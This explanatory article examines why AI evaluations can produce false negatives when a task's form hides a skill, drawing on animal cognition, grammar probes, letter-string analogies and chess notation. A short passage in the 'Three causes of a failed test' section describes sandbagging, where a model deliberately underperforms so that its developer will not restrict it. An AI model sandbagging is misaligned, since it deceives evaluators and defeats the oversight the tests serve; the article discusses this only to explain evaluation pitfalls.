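# Capabilities that human-designed AI evaluations miss because they appear in unfamiliar forms

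## What does it mean for a test to miss a capability?

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. Developers run evaluations before they release a system. Government institutes run them to look for dangerous skills, such as breaking into computer networks, and researchers run them to compare systems with one another and with people. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. People write most of these tasks, and they naturally write them to suit the ways people show what they know. But a system may have a skill and show it only in other ways, such as with certain tools or in an odd notation, and a low score will then make the skill look absent.

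The systems discussed here are mostly language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces its answer one token at a time. It can answer its input, the prompt, at once or first write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought". A model becomes an agent when it can act, observe the result and adjust. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the code that builds the prompts, calls the tools, tracks the state of the task and runs the loop. Evaluators often call the same code a scaffold. The tester chooses the prompt, the harness and whether the model writes out intermediate steps, so a score depends on those choices as well as on the model.

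### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists have described this problem in terms of competence and performance since the 1960s, when the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished what a speaker knows from what the speaker does with that knowledge on a particular occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) illustrates the difference with native English speakers, who occasionally say "swimmed" and lose track of sentences with too many nested clauses. They make these mistakes because of lapses in attention or limits on memory, even though they know the grammar. An English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin does lack the knowledge, but an observer who sees only the failures can't tell the two cases apart.

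Psychologists who study infants and animals often have to tell these cases apart, because their subjects cannot explain themselves. Babies drop even their favourite toys. This could mean that they don't expect objects to fall, or only that they have poor control of their hands. So experimenters tested infants without requiring them to use their hands, by showing them puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air. The infants stared longer at the floating object, as if it surprised them.

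Removing an obstacle to performance can also provide evidence that a subject lacks a capability. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers never learn to speak, but that might only mean that they have the wrong vocal tract. One project therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him sign language. Nim learned some vocabulary and short phrases but never the syntax. Since signing doesn't require a human vocal tract, Firestone thinks this failure makes it safer to conclude that the competence is missing.

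Firestone calls a comparison "species-fair" when it allows for each creature's constraints, and argues that comparisons with machines should do the same. Some image-recognition networks confidently label patterns of visual noise as, for example, a crossword puzzle. These answers seem less absurd given that the networks must pick from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same restriction, people tended to agree with the networks more often than chance would predict. Restricted labels don't explain every machine failure, however. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all of them stayed at or near chance, even though they had the same two possible answers that people have.

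The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a similar case with language models in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of a lecture at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. Her group asked models to work out a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. When the grids were given as images, models sometimes stated the intended rule correctly but drew the wrong grid because they had misjudged, for example, its dimensions. A test that scores only the final grid counts this as a failure of reasoning.

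Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, avoid the word "knowledge", which is arguably a human notion that begs the question when applied to machines. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard "under ideal conditions". They also observe that psychologists who study people use this distinction to explain away both successes and failures, while researchers who study language models use it almost exclusively to explain away successes.

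### Elephants, fish and mirrors

An early mirror test may have missed self-recognition in elephants because of how it was set up. In the mirror test, an experimenter marks an animal's body in a place the animal can see only in a mirror. If the animal looks in the mirror and then touches the mark on its own body, that counts as evidence that it recognises itself. In 1989 Daniel Povinelli reported that two Asian elephants had failed. In *Self-recognition in an Asian elephant*, Plotnik, de Waal and Reiss (2006) thought the set-up might be at fault, since the mirror had been relatively small and well out of reach of the elephants' trunks. They built a mirror almost two and a half metres square, sturdy enough for an elephant to handle, and installed it in a yard at the Bronx Zoo.

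All three elephants explored the mirror, and two tried to look over or behind it. All three later used it to inspect themselves; one slowly pulled her own ear towards the glass. The researchers then put a visible cross on one side of the head and an invisible one on the other, to control for smell and feel. On the first day, an elephant named Happy touched her head twelve times at the mirror or within 90 seconds of leaving it, always on or near the visible mark.

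The original paper supports a weaker claim than the common retelling, in which a bigger mirror revealed what a small one had hidden. Only Happy passed, and only once; on later marking days none of the three elephants touched the mark. Plotnik and colleagues suggest that the elephants had lost interest, as chimpanzees also do, and that a dab of paint means little to an animal that throws mud over itself. They may be right. However, the mirror's size and its accessibility changed together, and the elephants were different individuals, so nobody can say which change mattered or whether Povinelli's two would have passed in the Bronx. The result also remains in dispute. *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates* (Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary, 2025) reports that Gallup, who introduced the test, and Anderson argued as recently as 2020 that only chimpanzees, and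 to some degree orangutans, had passed it conclusively.

Mirror tests on cleaner wrasse, small reef fish that eat parasites off other fish, illustrate how the form of a test can hide a capability. Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022), in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, injected a coloured mark under the throat skin of six wrasse, using blue, green and brown in varying order. With a mirror present, none reacted to the blue or green mark, but all six scraped their throats when the mark was brown and looked like a parasite. Without a mirror, no fish scraped at any colour.

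Five of nine fish with no previous experience of mirrors also scraped within two hours, though less often, and the experimenters expect sceptics to take this as a sign of something simpler than self-recognition. That dispute hardly matters here. Whatever ability the scraping reveals, the same fish in front of the same kind of mirror showed it with one colour and not with two others, so an experimenter who had chosen blue would have recorded a negative result.

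Most mirror studies have used marks that mean nothing to the animal, and some species have other reasons to fail. Gorillas, for example, generally avoid looking one another in the face. But marmosets failed even when the mark was a dot of chocolate cream, a food they prize, and tried to lick it off the mirror. Researchers can also test without a mirror. Dale and Plotnik (2017), in *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success*, asked elephants to hand over a stick tied to the mat they were standing on. The elephants stepped off the mat significantly more often than in control trials where stepping off was unnecessary. This test measures a related ability rather than the same one, as often happens when the form of a test changes.

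### A score as a lower bound

"Ideal conditions" are hard to write into a test plan. Evaluators usually care about something more practical, namely what a model can do in some set-up that a person might really use. That can be made fairly exact. Let *a* stand for one arrangement of prompt, tools, time and partners, let *A* be the set of all realistic arrangements, and let *s(a)* be the model's average score on a kind of task under arrangement *a*. The model's capability on the task is then

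*C* = the maximum of *s(a)* over all *a* in *A*.

It follows at once that *s(a)* ≤ *C* for every realistic arrangement. Performance under any one of them is a lower bound on capability. Now suppose that some decision depends on whether the model reaches a threshold *t*. A test under arrangement *a* gives a false negative when

*s(a)* < *t* ≤ *C*,

that is, when the measured score falls short of the threshold but the best score reaches it. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, and the difference *C* − *s(a)* is the elicitation gap.

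In a hypothetical test, a tester asks a model to fix 100 software bugs. The model's developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can fix at least 50. The tester stops the model once it has read and written a set amount of text, called the token budget.

| Arrangement (invented) | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Immediate answer, no tools | 22 |
| Chain of thought, no tools | 34 |
| Scaffold that can run code, small token budget | 47 |
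| Same scaffold, ten times the token budget | 63 |
| Same again, with hints from someone who has seen the solutions | 88 |

The last row falls outside *A* because a person supplies part of the answer. The capability is therefore 63, and each of the first three rows is a false negative. The plainest test, with a score of 22, has an elicitation gap of 41. If the threshold were 70, that score would be a poor measurement but not a false negative, since the model could not reach 70 anyway.

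The third row is the worrying one because an evaluator who stopped there would have put in real effort and more than doubled the first score, but still drawn the wrong conclusion. They could not have known this from the score of 47 alone. In real evaluations, nobody knows *C*. Evaluators have only the best score anyone has found so far, which is a lower bound on *C*, so the elicitation gaps they measure will tend to be too small.

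A real test uses a limited number of tasks, so a lucky run can score above the true average, and someone who tries fifty prompts and reports the best result is partly reporting luck. It is also unclear what counts as "realistic". Most people would exclude the hints in the last row, but they may disagree about a week of further training on similar bugs, or a budget that only a government could afford. Widening *A* can raise *C* but never lower it, so two evaluators may agree on every score and still disagree about the capability.

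Under this definition, failure is also usually weaker evidence than success. One arrangement is enough to show that a model can reach a threshold, but showing that it can't requires ruling out every arrangement, including those nobody has tried. As another invented example, suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has some skill. If it has the skill, it passes the test 60% of the time, because the form of the test hides the skill in the other 40%. If it lacks the skill, it passes 5% of the time by luck. A pass then raises the probability that the model has the skill from 50% to about 92%, while a failure lowers it only to about 30%.

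That asymmetry depends on the test being hard to pass without the skill. Mitchell lists several ways benchmarks can fail this condition. For example, the questions may have been in the training data, or the model may exploit an accidental pattern in them. If a model without the skill passes half the time, a pass raises the probability that the model has the skill only from 50% to about 55%. So the lower bound applies to scores, and a high score does not establish that the test measures the intended skill.

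### Two ways to misread a result

Millière and Rathkopf describe two kinds of mistake that lead people to underrate language models. One, which they call "auxiliary oversight," is to assume that a model lacks a competence because it fails a task meant to measure that competence. The model may instead have failed because of auxiliary factors, which affect the result but are not part of the competence. Millière and Rathkopf distinguish three such factors.

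*Task demands* are things a test requires in addition to the skill it is meant to measure. For example, a test of sensitivity to grammar may ask for an explicit judgment of a sentence, and a test of analogy may require counting letters. A requirement counts as a task demand only if it lowers a model's performance and is conceptually independent of the skill. Human intuition is a poor guide to which requirements qualify, since a step that people take without noticing may be hard for a model.

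*Limits on computation* restrict how much processing a model can do before it answers. A model may fail a problem when it must answer at once but solve it when it can write a longer chain of thought, just as a student may get a sum wrong in her head but right on paper.

*Mechanistic interference* occurs when a model has a working method for a problem but another internal process disrupts the result. Millière and Rathkopf compare this to a bilingual child who stumbles in a vocabulary test because words from the other language intrude. In small networks trained on arithmetic, memorised answers can disrupt the output of a general method the network has already learned.

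Task demands and limits on computation are part of the arrangement, so a better arrangement can remove them. Interference, however, is inside the model. If no realistic prompt, tool or budget gets around it, Millière and Rathkopf would still speak of a latent competence, whereas the best-score definition gives a low capability. The best-score answer seems right for someone who wants to know what people could get the model to do now, but it could badly mislead someone worried about what a little more training might bring out, unless *A* includes that training.

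One worry is that any failure could be blamed on an auxiliary factor. Requiring that factor to be conceptually independent of the capability helps, but people can disagree about what is independent. They still dispute, for example, whether counting is part of a given analogy problem. Millière and Rathkopf answer that the cause of the failure must lie in different parts of the system from those that explain its successes, and that the most direct way to check is to look inside the model. This standard is demanding, but until someone meets it, or at least shows that the score rises when the supposed obstacle is removed, the claim that an auxiliary factor caused the failure is only a hypothesis.

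The other bias they describe, "mechanistic chauvinism", concerns successes. A model does as well as people or better, but by a different method, and the observer takes the difference itself as proof that the competence isn't genuine. Whether it is genuine depends on how far the method generalises, which they illustrate with addition. A model that has only memorised a huge table of sums can't add, because it fails on any sum outside the table, but a model with a general procedure can, even if no human has ever added that way.

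In such a case, the skill is overlooked when somebody interprets the result. The score does not fall below a threshold, so this is not a false negative in the sense defined above. Not every complaint about method is chauvinistic, however. In the text version of Mitchell's grid puzzles, where numbers stood for colours, the models stated the correct and intended rule in about 70% of the cases where they got the grid right, compared with about 90% for people. Some of the models' other rules relied on arithmetical properties of the colour codes, which are arbitrary. Such a rule can fail if somebody assigns the codes differently, so marking it down is fair by Millière and Rathkopf's criterion.

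### Is there any other yardstick?

Millière and Rathkopf consider an objection to the second bias they describe. It holds that human cognition should be the standard, because the only undisputed examples of thinking with language are human and language models learn from human-written text.

They reply that it depends on how the standard is used. Research has to start from human abilities, but it should treat them as a template for the search, not as conditions that anything must meet to count as cognitive. They borrow the philosopher Ali Boyle's term "investigative kinds" for categories used this way. They add that whether a model has some competence should be an empirical question. If the competence is defined partly by its physical implementation, a system that runs on silicon fails automatically, whatever experiments show. So the comparison should concern the procedure, not the hardware.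 As researchers learn how models solve problems, they can revise their initial categories, which may end up quite different from the human ones.

This deals well with the objection as a point about definitions, but it helps less with the practical difficulty. A search that starts from human templates will find the human-like abilities first, and nothing guarantees that the revisions will ever reach an ability with no human counterpart. People also tend to score non-humans against an inflated picture of human competence, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation" in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. Firestone gives an example of a human-based measure that would misjudge a human. One scheme rates machines as more or less "brain-like" by how well they match human benchmarks, and a small child would almost certainly score low on the behavioural part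 despite having a human brain.

### Three causes of a failed test

A model may fail a test because it lacks the skill, because the form of the test hides the skill, or because it is underperforming on purpose. Changing the form helps to distinguish the first two cases, but mainly by showing that a skill was hidden. If the score rises when the tester removes a demand or allows more tokens, without giving away part of the answer, then the earlier form was hiding some ability. If the score stays the same, the skill may be absent, or nobody may have thought of the arrangement that would reveal it. Nim's failure at sign language is persuasive because the project removed the most plausible obstacle, though it did not remove every possible one.

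A model is sandbagging when it could do a task under the conditions of the test but deliberately gives a worse answer, for instance because a high score would lead its developer to restrict it. The result is still a false negative by the definition above, since the score falls short of what the model can do. But clearer wording or a larger token budget may not help, because the obstacle is the model's goals and what it can work out about its situation. Investigating these requires different work from finding a form of the task in which a model that is trying to do well can succeed.

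## Can the way a question is asked hide a skill?

Many tests of language models come from psychology, where the subjects are usually people. An adult volunteer who reads "Which of these two sentences is better?" knows what sort of answer the experimenter wants and usually tries to give it. A language model has mostly learned to continue text, and it processes a question about a sentence as more text to continue. So a model could have learned English grammar and still do badly on questions about it.

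### Asking about a sentence or measuring its probability

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared two ways of testing a language model's knowledge of grammar. One way is to show the model two sentences, such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied", numbered 1 and 2, and ask which is better English. To answer, the model has to know the grammar, but it also has to interpret the question, compare the sentences and match its choice to a number.

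The other way asks the model nothing. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Both sentences begin with "every child", so that part cancels out when we divide one probability by the other:

*P*(every child has studied) / *P*(every child have studied) = [*P*(has | every child) / *P*(have | every child)] × [*P*(studied | every child has) / *P*(studied | every child have)].

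Suppose that after "every child" the model gives "has" a probability of 4% and "have" 0.1%, and that "studied" is equally likely after either. The correct sentence is then 40 times as probable as the incorrect one, so the model passes, even though it would hardly ever produce either sentence when generating text freely.

Hu and Levy tried both methods on six models, three from the Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Besides grammar, they tested whether models could predict the last word of a sentence and whether they preferred sensible endings to silly ones (an archer releases an arrow, not an interview). Measuring probabilities nearly always gave the best score, with a few exceptions, such as the smallest Flan-T5 model, which predicted last words best when given an instruction. Among the models that did better than chance, accuracy also rose when the question put the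 two sentences side by side instead of asking about one at a time. The further the wording moved from plain continuation, the less the models' answers agreed with their own probabilities.

Hu and Levy conclude that failing such questions does not prove that a model lacks the grammar. That seems right, and it mattered at the time because linguists were drawing large conclusions about language models from these questions.

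Comparing probabilities is clearly a "realistic arrangement" for a model whose weights are public, since a programmer could build a simple grammar checker that way. But it may be impossible for a model behind a company's interface. OpenAI removed the option of reading arbitrary word probabilities from one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper.

### Smaller models lose more

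Millière and Rathkopf credit the "every child" example to Hu and Frank's 2024 paper, *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, but it comes from an earlier paper by Hu and Levy. Hu and Frank added the effect of model size. Extra task demands hurt young children's performance more than older children's, and Hu and Frank wanted to know whether the same holds for less capable models.

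Hu and Frank tested 13 open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. None had received the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On both grammar and word prediction, the advantage of measuring a model's probabilities directly over asking the model shrank as models grew, and it also shrank during training. They tested one 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo, at ten stages of its training. Its word prediction levelled off early when they measured probabilities but kept improving slowly when they asked, so someone who only asked would have concluded that the ability developed later than it did.

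Hu and Frank also compared letting a model write its own answer with making it choose between given answers. I put less weight on that result than on the grammar result.

One of their problems says that a chair and a coat together cost $13 and that the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 is the tempting answer. A model that understands nothing will pick the right one of two answers half the time but will almost never write "$1.50" itself. So even a model with no hidden skill would show a gap between choosing and writing the answer, and the gap would shrink as the model learned. The small models slightly preferred the correct answer to the tempting one but much preferred odd answers to both, which doesn't look much like hidden reasoning. The link between model size and the gap was also not statistically significant on these problems.

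The grammar comparison avoids this difficulty because guessing scores 50% under both methods. But two of the model families, Pythia and OLMo, stayed close to chance at every size when Hu and Frank asked them, so the shrinking gap comes mainly from the other families.

### Nested sentences

Measuring probabilities doesn't remove every obstacle. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues used that method in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (2022) and still got a result that later work overturned. They gave models the start of sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are...", in which one subject and verb (man, holds) sit inside another pair (keys, are). A model passed if it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one.

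The English models made almost no errors on the inner verb when the sentence lacked "near the cabinet". When the phrase was added, they fell below chance in the hardest condition, where a singular noun stands between two plural ones, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds". People also found the inner verb hard in an earlier experiment, but they stayed above chance. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the models' grasp of syntax was brittle compared with humans'.

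Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, noticed that the people had done 40 practice trials, with feedback after each one, while the models were given only the beginning of a sentence. He compares this kind of test to shouting a question at a stranger in the street. Lampinen (2024) points out in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* that text on the internet is full of grammatical mistakes, especially in long sentences, so a model with no other context may be predicting a writer who gets the verb wrong.

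Lampinen therefore put a few correct sentences in front of each test item, such as "The computer that the children build is fancy." The test items shared no nouns or verbs with these examples. Without the examples, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla did worse than chance in two difficult conditions. With two examples of the easier, shorter kind, it made fewer errors than people in every condition. With eight examples, its error rate stayed below 10% in every condition. A model a tenth of the size also beat the human scores.

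To check whether the examples had taught the model the construction, Lampinen used eight sentences with no nesting, and Chinchilla still did far better than people in the hardest condition. The prompt seems to have worked mainly by signalling that careful, grammatical text was coming. Using a larger model doesn't explain the improvement, since the same model failed without the prompt, but the smaller models in the original study might have gained less.

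The comparison with people is rougher. The human participants read Italian and had until the end of the sentence to spot an error, whereas the models read English and had to choose the next word. Lampinen also reanalyzed the human data and found that people were not clearly above chance the first time they saw the hardest structures after training. But only 55 people completed the experiment, and each saw the hardest structure five times, so the data can't show how much they learned during it.

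Some linguists reject the idea that language models have a competence which their performance hides. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that people can untangle nested sentences with more time and memory, but that there is no reason to expect more of either to change a language model's behaviour. That argument is hard to maintain for reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested six models on comprehension questions about sentences with up to six levels of nesting, and the reasoning models were more accurate.

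However, all the models got worse as the nesting deepened, and worse still when the sentence described something implausible. The reasoning models sometimes chose the plausible reading over the one the grammar required. Understanding who did what to whom is a different task from choosing a verb form, so these failures don't contradict Lampinen's result, but they limit what it shows about nested sentences in general.

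### Scrambled alphabets

A longer dispute concerns analogies between strings of letters. If *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, most people say that *i j k l* should become *i j k m*. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3 puzzles like this and other kinds of analogy, and found that it matched or surpassed people in most settings.

Critics suspected that the model was relying on familiar sequences. In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) replaced the alphabet with a scrambled one that begins *x y l k w b f z t n*. In that alphabet, if *x y l k* becomes *x y l w*, then *b f z t* should become *b f z n*. Such tests rest on the principle that a general skill should work about equally well when only the conventions change. For example, someone who understands addition should be able to do it in base 9. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu and colleagues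 (2023) applied this principle to a wide range of tasks.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, scrambled between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet and made up alphabets of symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets, while GPT-3 scored 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about equally well whichever alphabet they used, but the models' scores fell sharply on the unfamiliar ones. On harder puzzles, both people and models did badly and the contrast faded.

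Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied to Hodel and West and to an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell. They argued that a scrambled alphabet forces the solver to work out each letter's position in a list, which requires counting, and language models were known to count badly. People can look back at the list. To test this explanation, Webb and colleagues gave GPT-4 the ability to write and run code. It used code to look up the letters' positions, without being told to, and then performed about as well as people. Without code it did significantly worse.

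The experiment changed more than the counting, however. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only the answer, but let the version with code reason at length first. When the version with code declined to answer, they ran it again until it answered. They also tested it on 120 problems, compared with 600 for the version without code. The improvement may have come from the code, the written reasoning or both, so the experiment doesn't establish that counting was the obstacle. It does show that GPT-4 could solve these puzzles under a realistic setup, which makes the earlier low score a poor guide to what the model could do.

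The critics have good evidence against the counting explanation. Lewis and Mitchell asked the models directly which letter came before or after another in each made-up alphabet, and the models mostly answered correctly. The models did especially badly with the symbol alphabets, although for the simplest puzzles these contained only ten symbols and so should have been easier to count through. (Each model saw only 40 of those puzzles, and the symbols themselves may have caused trouble.)

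Lewis and Mitchell found a similar drop in a puzzle with no alphabet, where the solver must fill the gap in a grid of digits. When the gap could be anywhere instead of always at the bottom right, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's went from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could say where the gap was, at least in the one grid that Lewis and Mitchell used to check. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference. Moving the gap might add a demand for models, because a gap at the end makes the answer the next thing in the text, which is what models learn to predict. That explanation would need its own test.

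There is also disagreement about what counts as part of the skill. Once code converts the letters to positions, *x y l k* becomes 1 2 3 4, and the puzzle is familiar again. Webb and colleagues regard that conversion as a chore that comes before the analogy. A critic could say that seeing an odd string as an ordered sequence is a large part of making the analogy, so the code did some of what the test was meant to measure.

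Comparing errors puzzle by puzzle would help decide between these readings. A researcher could ask a model to find the positions and neighbours of all the letters in a puzzle, with no analogy involved, and then to solve the puzzle itself, requiring an immediate answer both times. If counting is the obstacle, the model should fail mainly on puzzles whose letters it has misplaced. If it places the letters correctly and still fails, something else is causing the failure. The researcher could then examine the model's internal workings to see whether it uses the same method for ordinary and scrambled alphabets.

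Later models have made the practical question easier to answer. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five newer models on the scrambled-alphabet puzzles. In the harder version, the rule moves two places along the alphabet instead of one.

| Model | Steps of one letter | Steps of two letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
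| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

Four of the five models beat the 51.5% that people scored on the harder version in the study by Webb and colleagues. The set-up that Long and colleagues describe includes no code tool. Even at low reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 solved 89% of the easier puzzles. A scrambled alphabet is therefore no longer a general barrier for language models, though GLM-5.3's score shows that a recent model can still struggle with one.

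We can't infer from these scores what GPT-4 was doing in 2024, because the newer models may have gained the skill, the ability to count, or both. All the puzzles also use the same scrambled alphabet, and researchers had published similar puzzles well before these models appeared, so some of the material may have been in the training data. Using a new scrambled alphabet for each puzzle would be a better test.

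The averages also hide some odd failures. Qwen3.8-27B solved only 3% of the harder puzzles that involved repairing a sequence with one wrong letter, but about 75% of the rest. Some of the newer models' errors may be defensible answers, because Long and colleagues accepted only one answer to each puzzle. Webb and colleagues found that 46% of the mistakes made by GPT-4 with code followed a different but valid rule.

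### Asking a model how sure it is

The difference between asking and measuring also appears in recent work on confidence. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 13 psychological tests for 54 open models. In one test, the model answers two-choice questions and states its confidence in each answer. A useful measure is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A model scores 0.5 if its confidence carries no information about which answers are correct, and 1 if it is always more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones.

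People scored 0.71 and the models only 0.57, which suggests that the models had little ability to tell when they were right. Hou and colleagues then reran 51 of the models and recorded the probabilities each assigned to the two possible answers, treating a higher probability on the chosen answer as greater confidence. They could compute this measure for 48 models, which scored 0.71, about the same as people. A subset of 41 models with more complete data scored 0.76, and in 39 of them the probabilities did better than the stated confidence. The researchers chose the cut-off for that subset after seeing the data, so the figure for all 48 is safer.

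Whether this is a hidden skill depends on what the test is for. A developer who wants software to flag doubtful answers can use the model's probabilities, so the poor verbal reports give a false negative. But the probabilities don't help a user who can only ask "Are you sure?", because that user gets only the verbal reports. The nine largest models came closer to people in their stated confidence, as Hu and Frank's results would suggest, but the estimate is very uncertain with so few models.

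Models can also express confidence by betting on their answers, but their bets can reflect a preference for a label instead. Hou and colleagues asked models to sort strings of letters by whether they followed a hidden grammar and then to bet one or two sweets on each answer. Of the 54 models, 37 always made the same bet. Gemma3 27B sorted 87% of the strings correctly and bet low every time. When the researchers labelled the bets A and B and then swapped the labels, 30 of the 51 models they reran kept choosing the same letter at least 90% of the time. Most of the constant bettors were thus choosing a label, so their bets are very weak evidence of their confidence.

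Presentation also mattered when Hou and colleagues tested models on false beliefs. In such tests, the test-taker reads a story about someone who is wrong about where an object is, then answers questions such as where that person will look for it. The models answered 77% of these questions correctly, compared with 98% for people. But the number of models that got all 14 main questions right ranged from 16 to 34, depending on how the same stories were presented.

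## Which skills show only in unusual notations and encodings?

People who know chess can follow a game on a board, in a diagram or in a written list of moves. Language models' ability to play has depended much more on how the game is written down. In 2023 this led people to believe that the best models could not play at all.

### Playing from the game record

Chess players measure their strength with Elo ratings. A player rated *R* should score on average

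*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*opp − *R*)/400))

points per game against an opponent rated *R*opp, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. An advantage of 400 points therefore means about 0.91 points per game. A good club player might have a rating of 1800.

In September 2023, the programmer Grant Slatton tried to get GPT-4 to play chess at a rating of about 1000. He gave it long instructions, descriptions of the board and room to reason step by step, but it lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead. Soon afterwards, Slatton (2023) tried a new OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and estimated its rating at about 1800. It beat the engine Stockfish at a setting he rated at 1700 and lost respectably at 2000.

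The new model was a completion model, which simply continues whatever text it receives. GPT-4 was a chat model, which OpenAI had trained further to reply to messages. The two kinds of model usually received a game in different forms:

| | Game record | Chat request |
|---|---|---|
| Text before the moves | A header with the names and ratings of two grandmasters | An instruction to act as a chess tutor and suggest a move without commentary |
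| The moves | `1. e4 e5 2. Qh5 Nc6 3. Bc4` | `1. e4 e5 2. Qh5 Nc6 3. Bc4` |
| What the model must write | The next move in the record | A reply to the request |
| Where similar text is common | Collections of real games | Conversations with an assistant |

White is threatening checkmate, and a person who could see this in one column would see it in the other.

In *Playing chess with large language models* (2023), the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini describes a few dozen games against gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, using the game-record form. The games reached positions that had never occurred online, and the model still played well, so it can't simply have been copying games from its training data. It also played at least a few thousand moves without making an illegal one.

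The model came closest to an illegal move because of a missing space. In chess notation, castling is `O-O` on the king's side and `O-O-O` on the queen's side. When Carlini's colleague castled on the king's side, the model added `-O`, which turned the colleague's move into queen's-side castling. An automatic scorer could have counted that as a failure at chess.

Carlini stresses that the model was continuing a game record, not trying to win. When he started a game with a joke opening, in which White brings out the king on the second move, the model answered with the same terrible move for Black, as people often do when they play this opening for fun. He also gave it each puzzle in two versions that reached the same position, one through the moves of the real game and the other through legal moves that no sensible players would choose. The model solved only about half as many puzzles after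 the implausible moves.

Perhaps the strange moves signalled that the players were weak, so the model predicted a weak move next. This would resemble Lampinen's suggestion that models get verbs wrong because people on the internet do. Or the strange moves may have made it harder for the model to keep track of the pieces. Carlini's test can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a tester who used odd games to rule out memorisation would also have made the model play worse.

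### Why did the chat models fail?

In November 2024 the blogger Dynomight had a range of models play chess against Stockfish. Most were terrible, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was again the exception. Dynomight and his readers suggested that OpenAI might have trained that model on more chess, that chat training might have destroyed the skill in the others, or that the chat format might have hidden a skill they still had.

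Training data probably explains part of the pattern. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, cites an OpenAI paper which says that GPT-4's training data included records of chess games, all between players rated 1800 or higher. He thinks this explains why no other company's models had shown any talent for chess at the time. But the training data can't explain why OpenAI's own chat models did so badly.

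Dynomight's second round of experiments is better evidence on that point. Willison reports that two changes to the prompt made GPT-4o, a chat model, play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The new prompt included three examples of a game so far and a valid next move, and it had the model repeat all the moves of the game before adding its own.

Three examples are too few to teach chess, so GPT-4o must already have had most of the skill. Repeating the moves may have helped it keep track of the board. It also turned the reply into a game record, the form in which the model had probably seen most of its chess.

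Dynomight's experiment is stronger evidence of a hidden skill than Slatton's 2023 comparison. Slatton compared two different models, so the success of one didn't prove that the other had the same skill. Dynomight changed the prompt and kept the model the same. GPT-4o's earlier low score was therefore a false negative for any threshold between its two levels of play. The open models that also lost to Stockfish may really have lacked the skill.

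### How models play now

The best models no longer need a bare game record. On a public leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, models play one another and chess programs of known strength. Each model receives the position in two notations as well as the list of moves, so success doesn't depend on the tester choosing the right one. These were some of the ratings in November 2026:

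| Player | Rating | Games | Moves legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | 2243 | 13 | 99.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 1996 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high effort | 1867 | 11 | 98.2% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1643 | 118 | 99.6% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 645 | 68 | 97.5% |
| Program that moves at random | 400 | 2,003 | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 6 | 204 | 86.9% |
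| gpt-3.5-turbo (chat model) | −500 | 299 | 47.8% |

The top ratings are uncertain because they rest on few games; the range for Gemini 4 Carbon is 2038 to 2449. But gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, released in 2023, is still the highest-rated model that doesn't reason before it answers. The chat model with almost the same name ranks below a program that moves at random. It can rank that low because a player forfeits after two illegal attempts at the same move, and the random program makes only legal moves.

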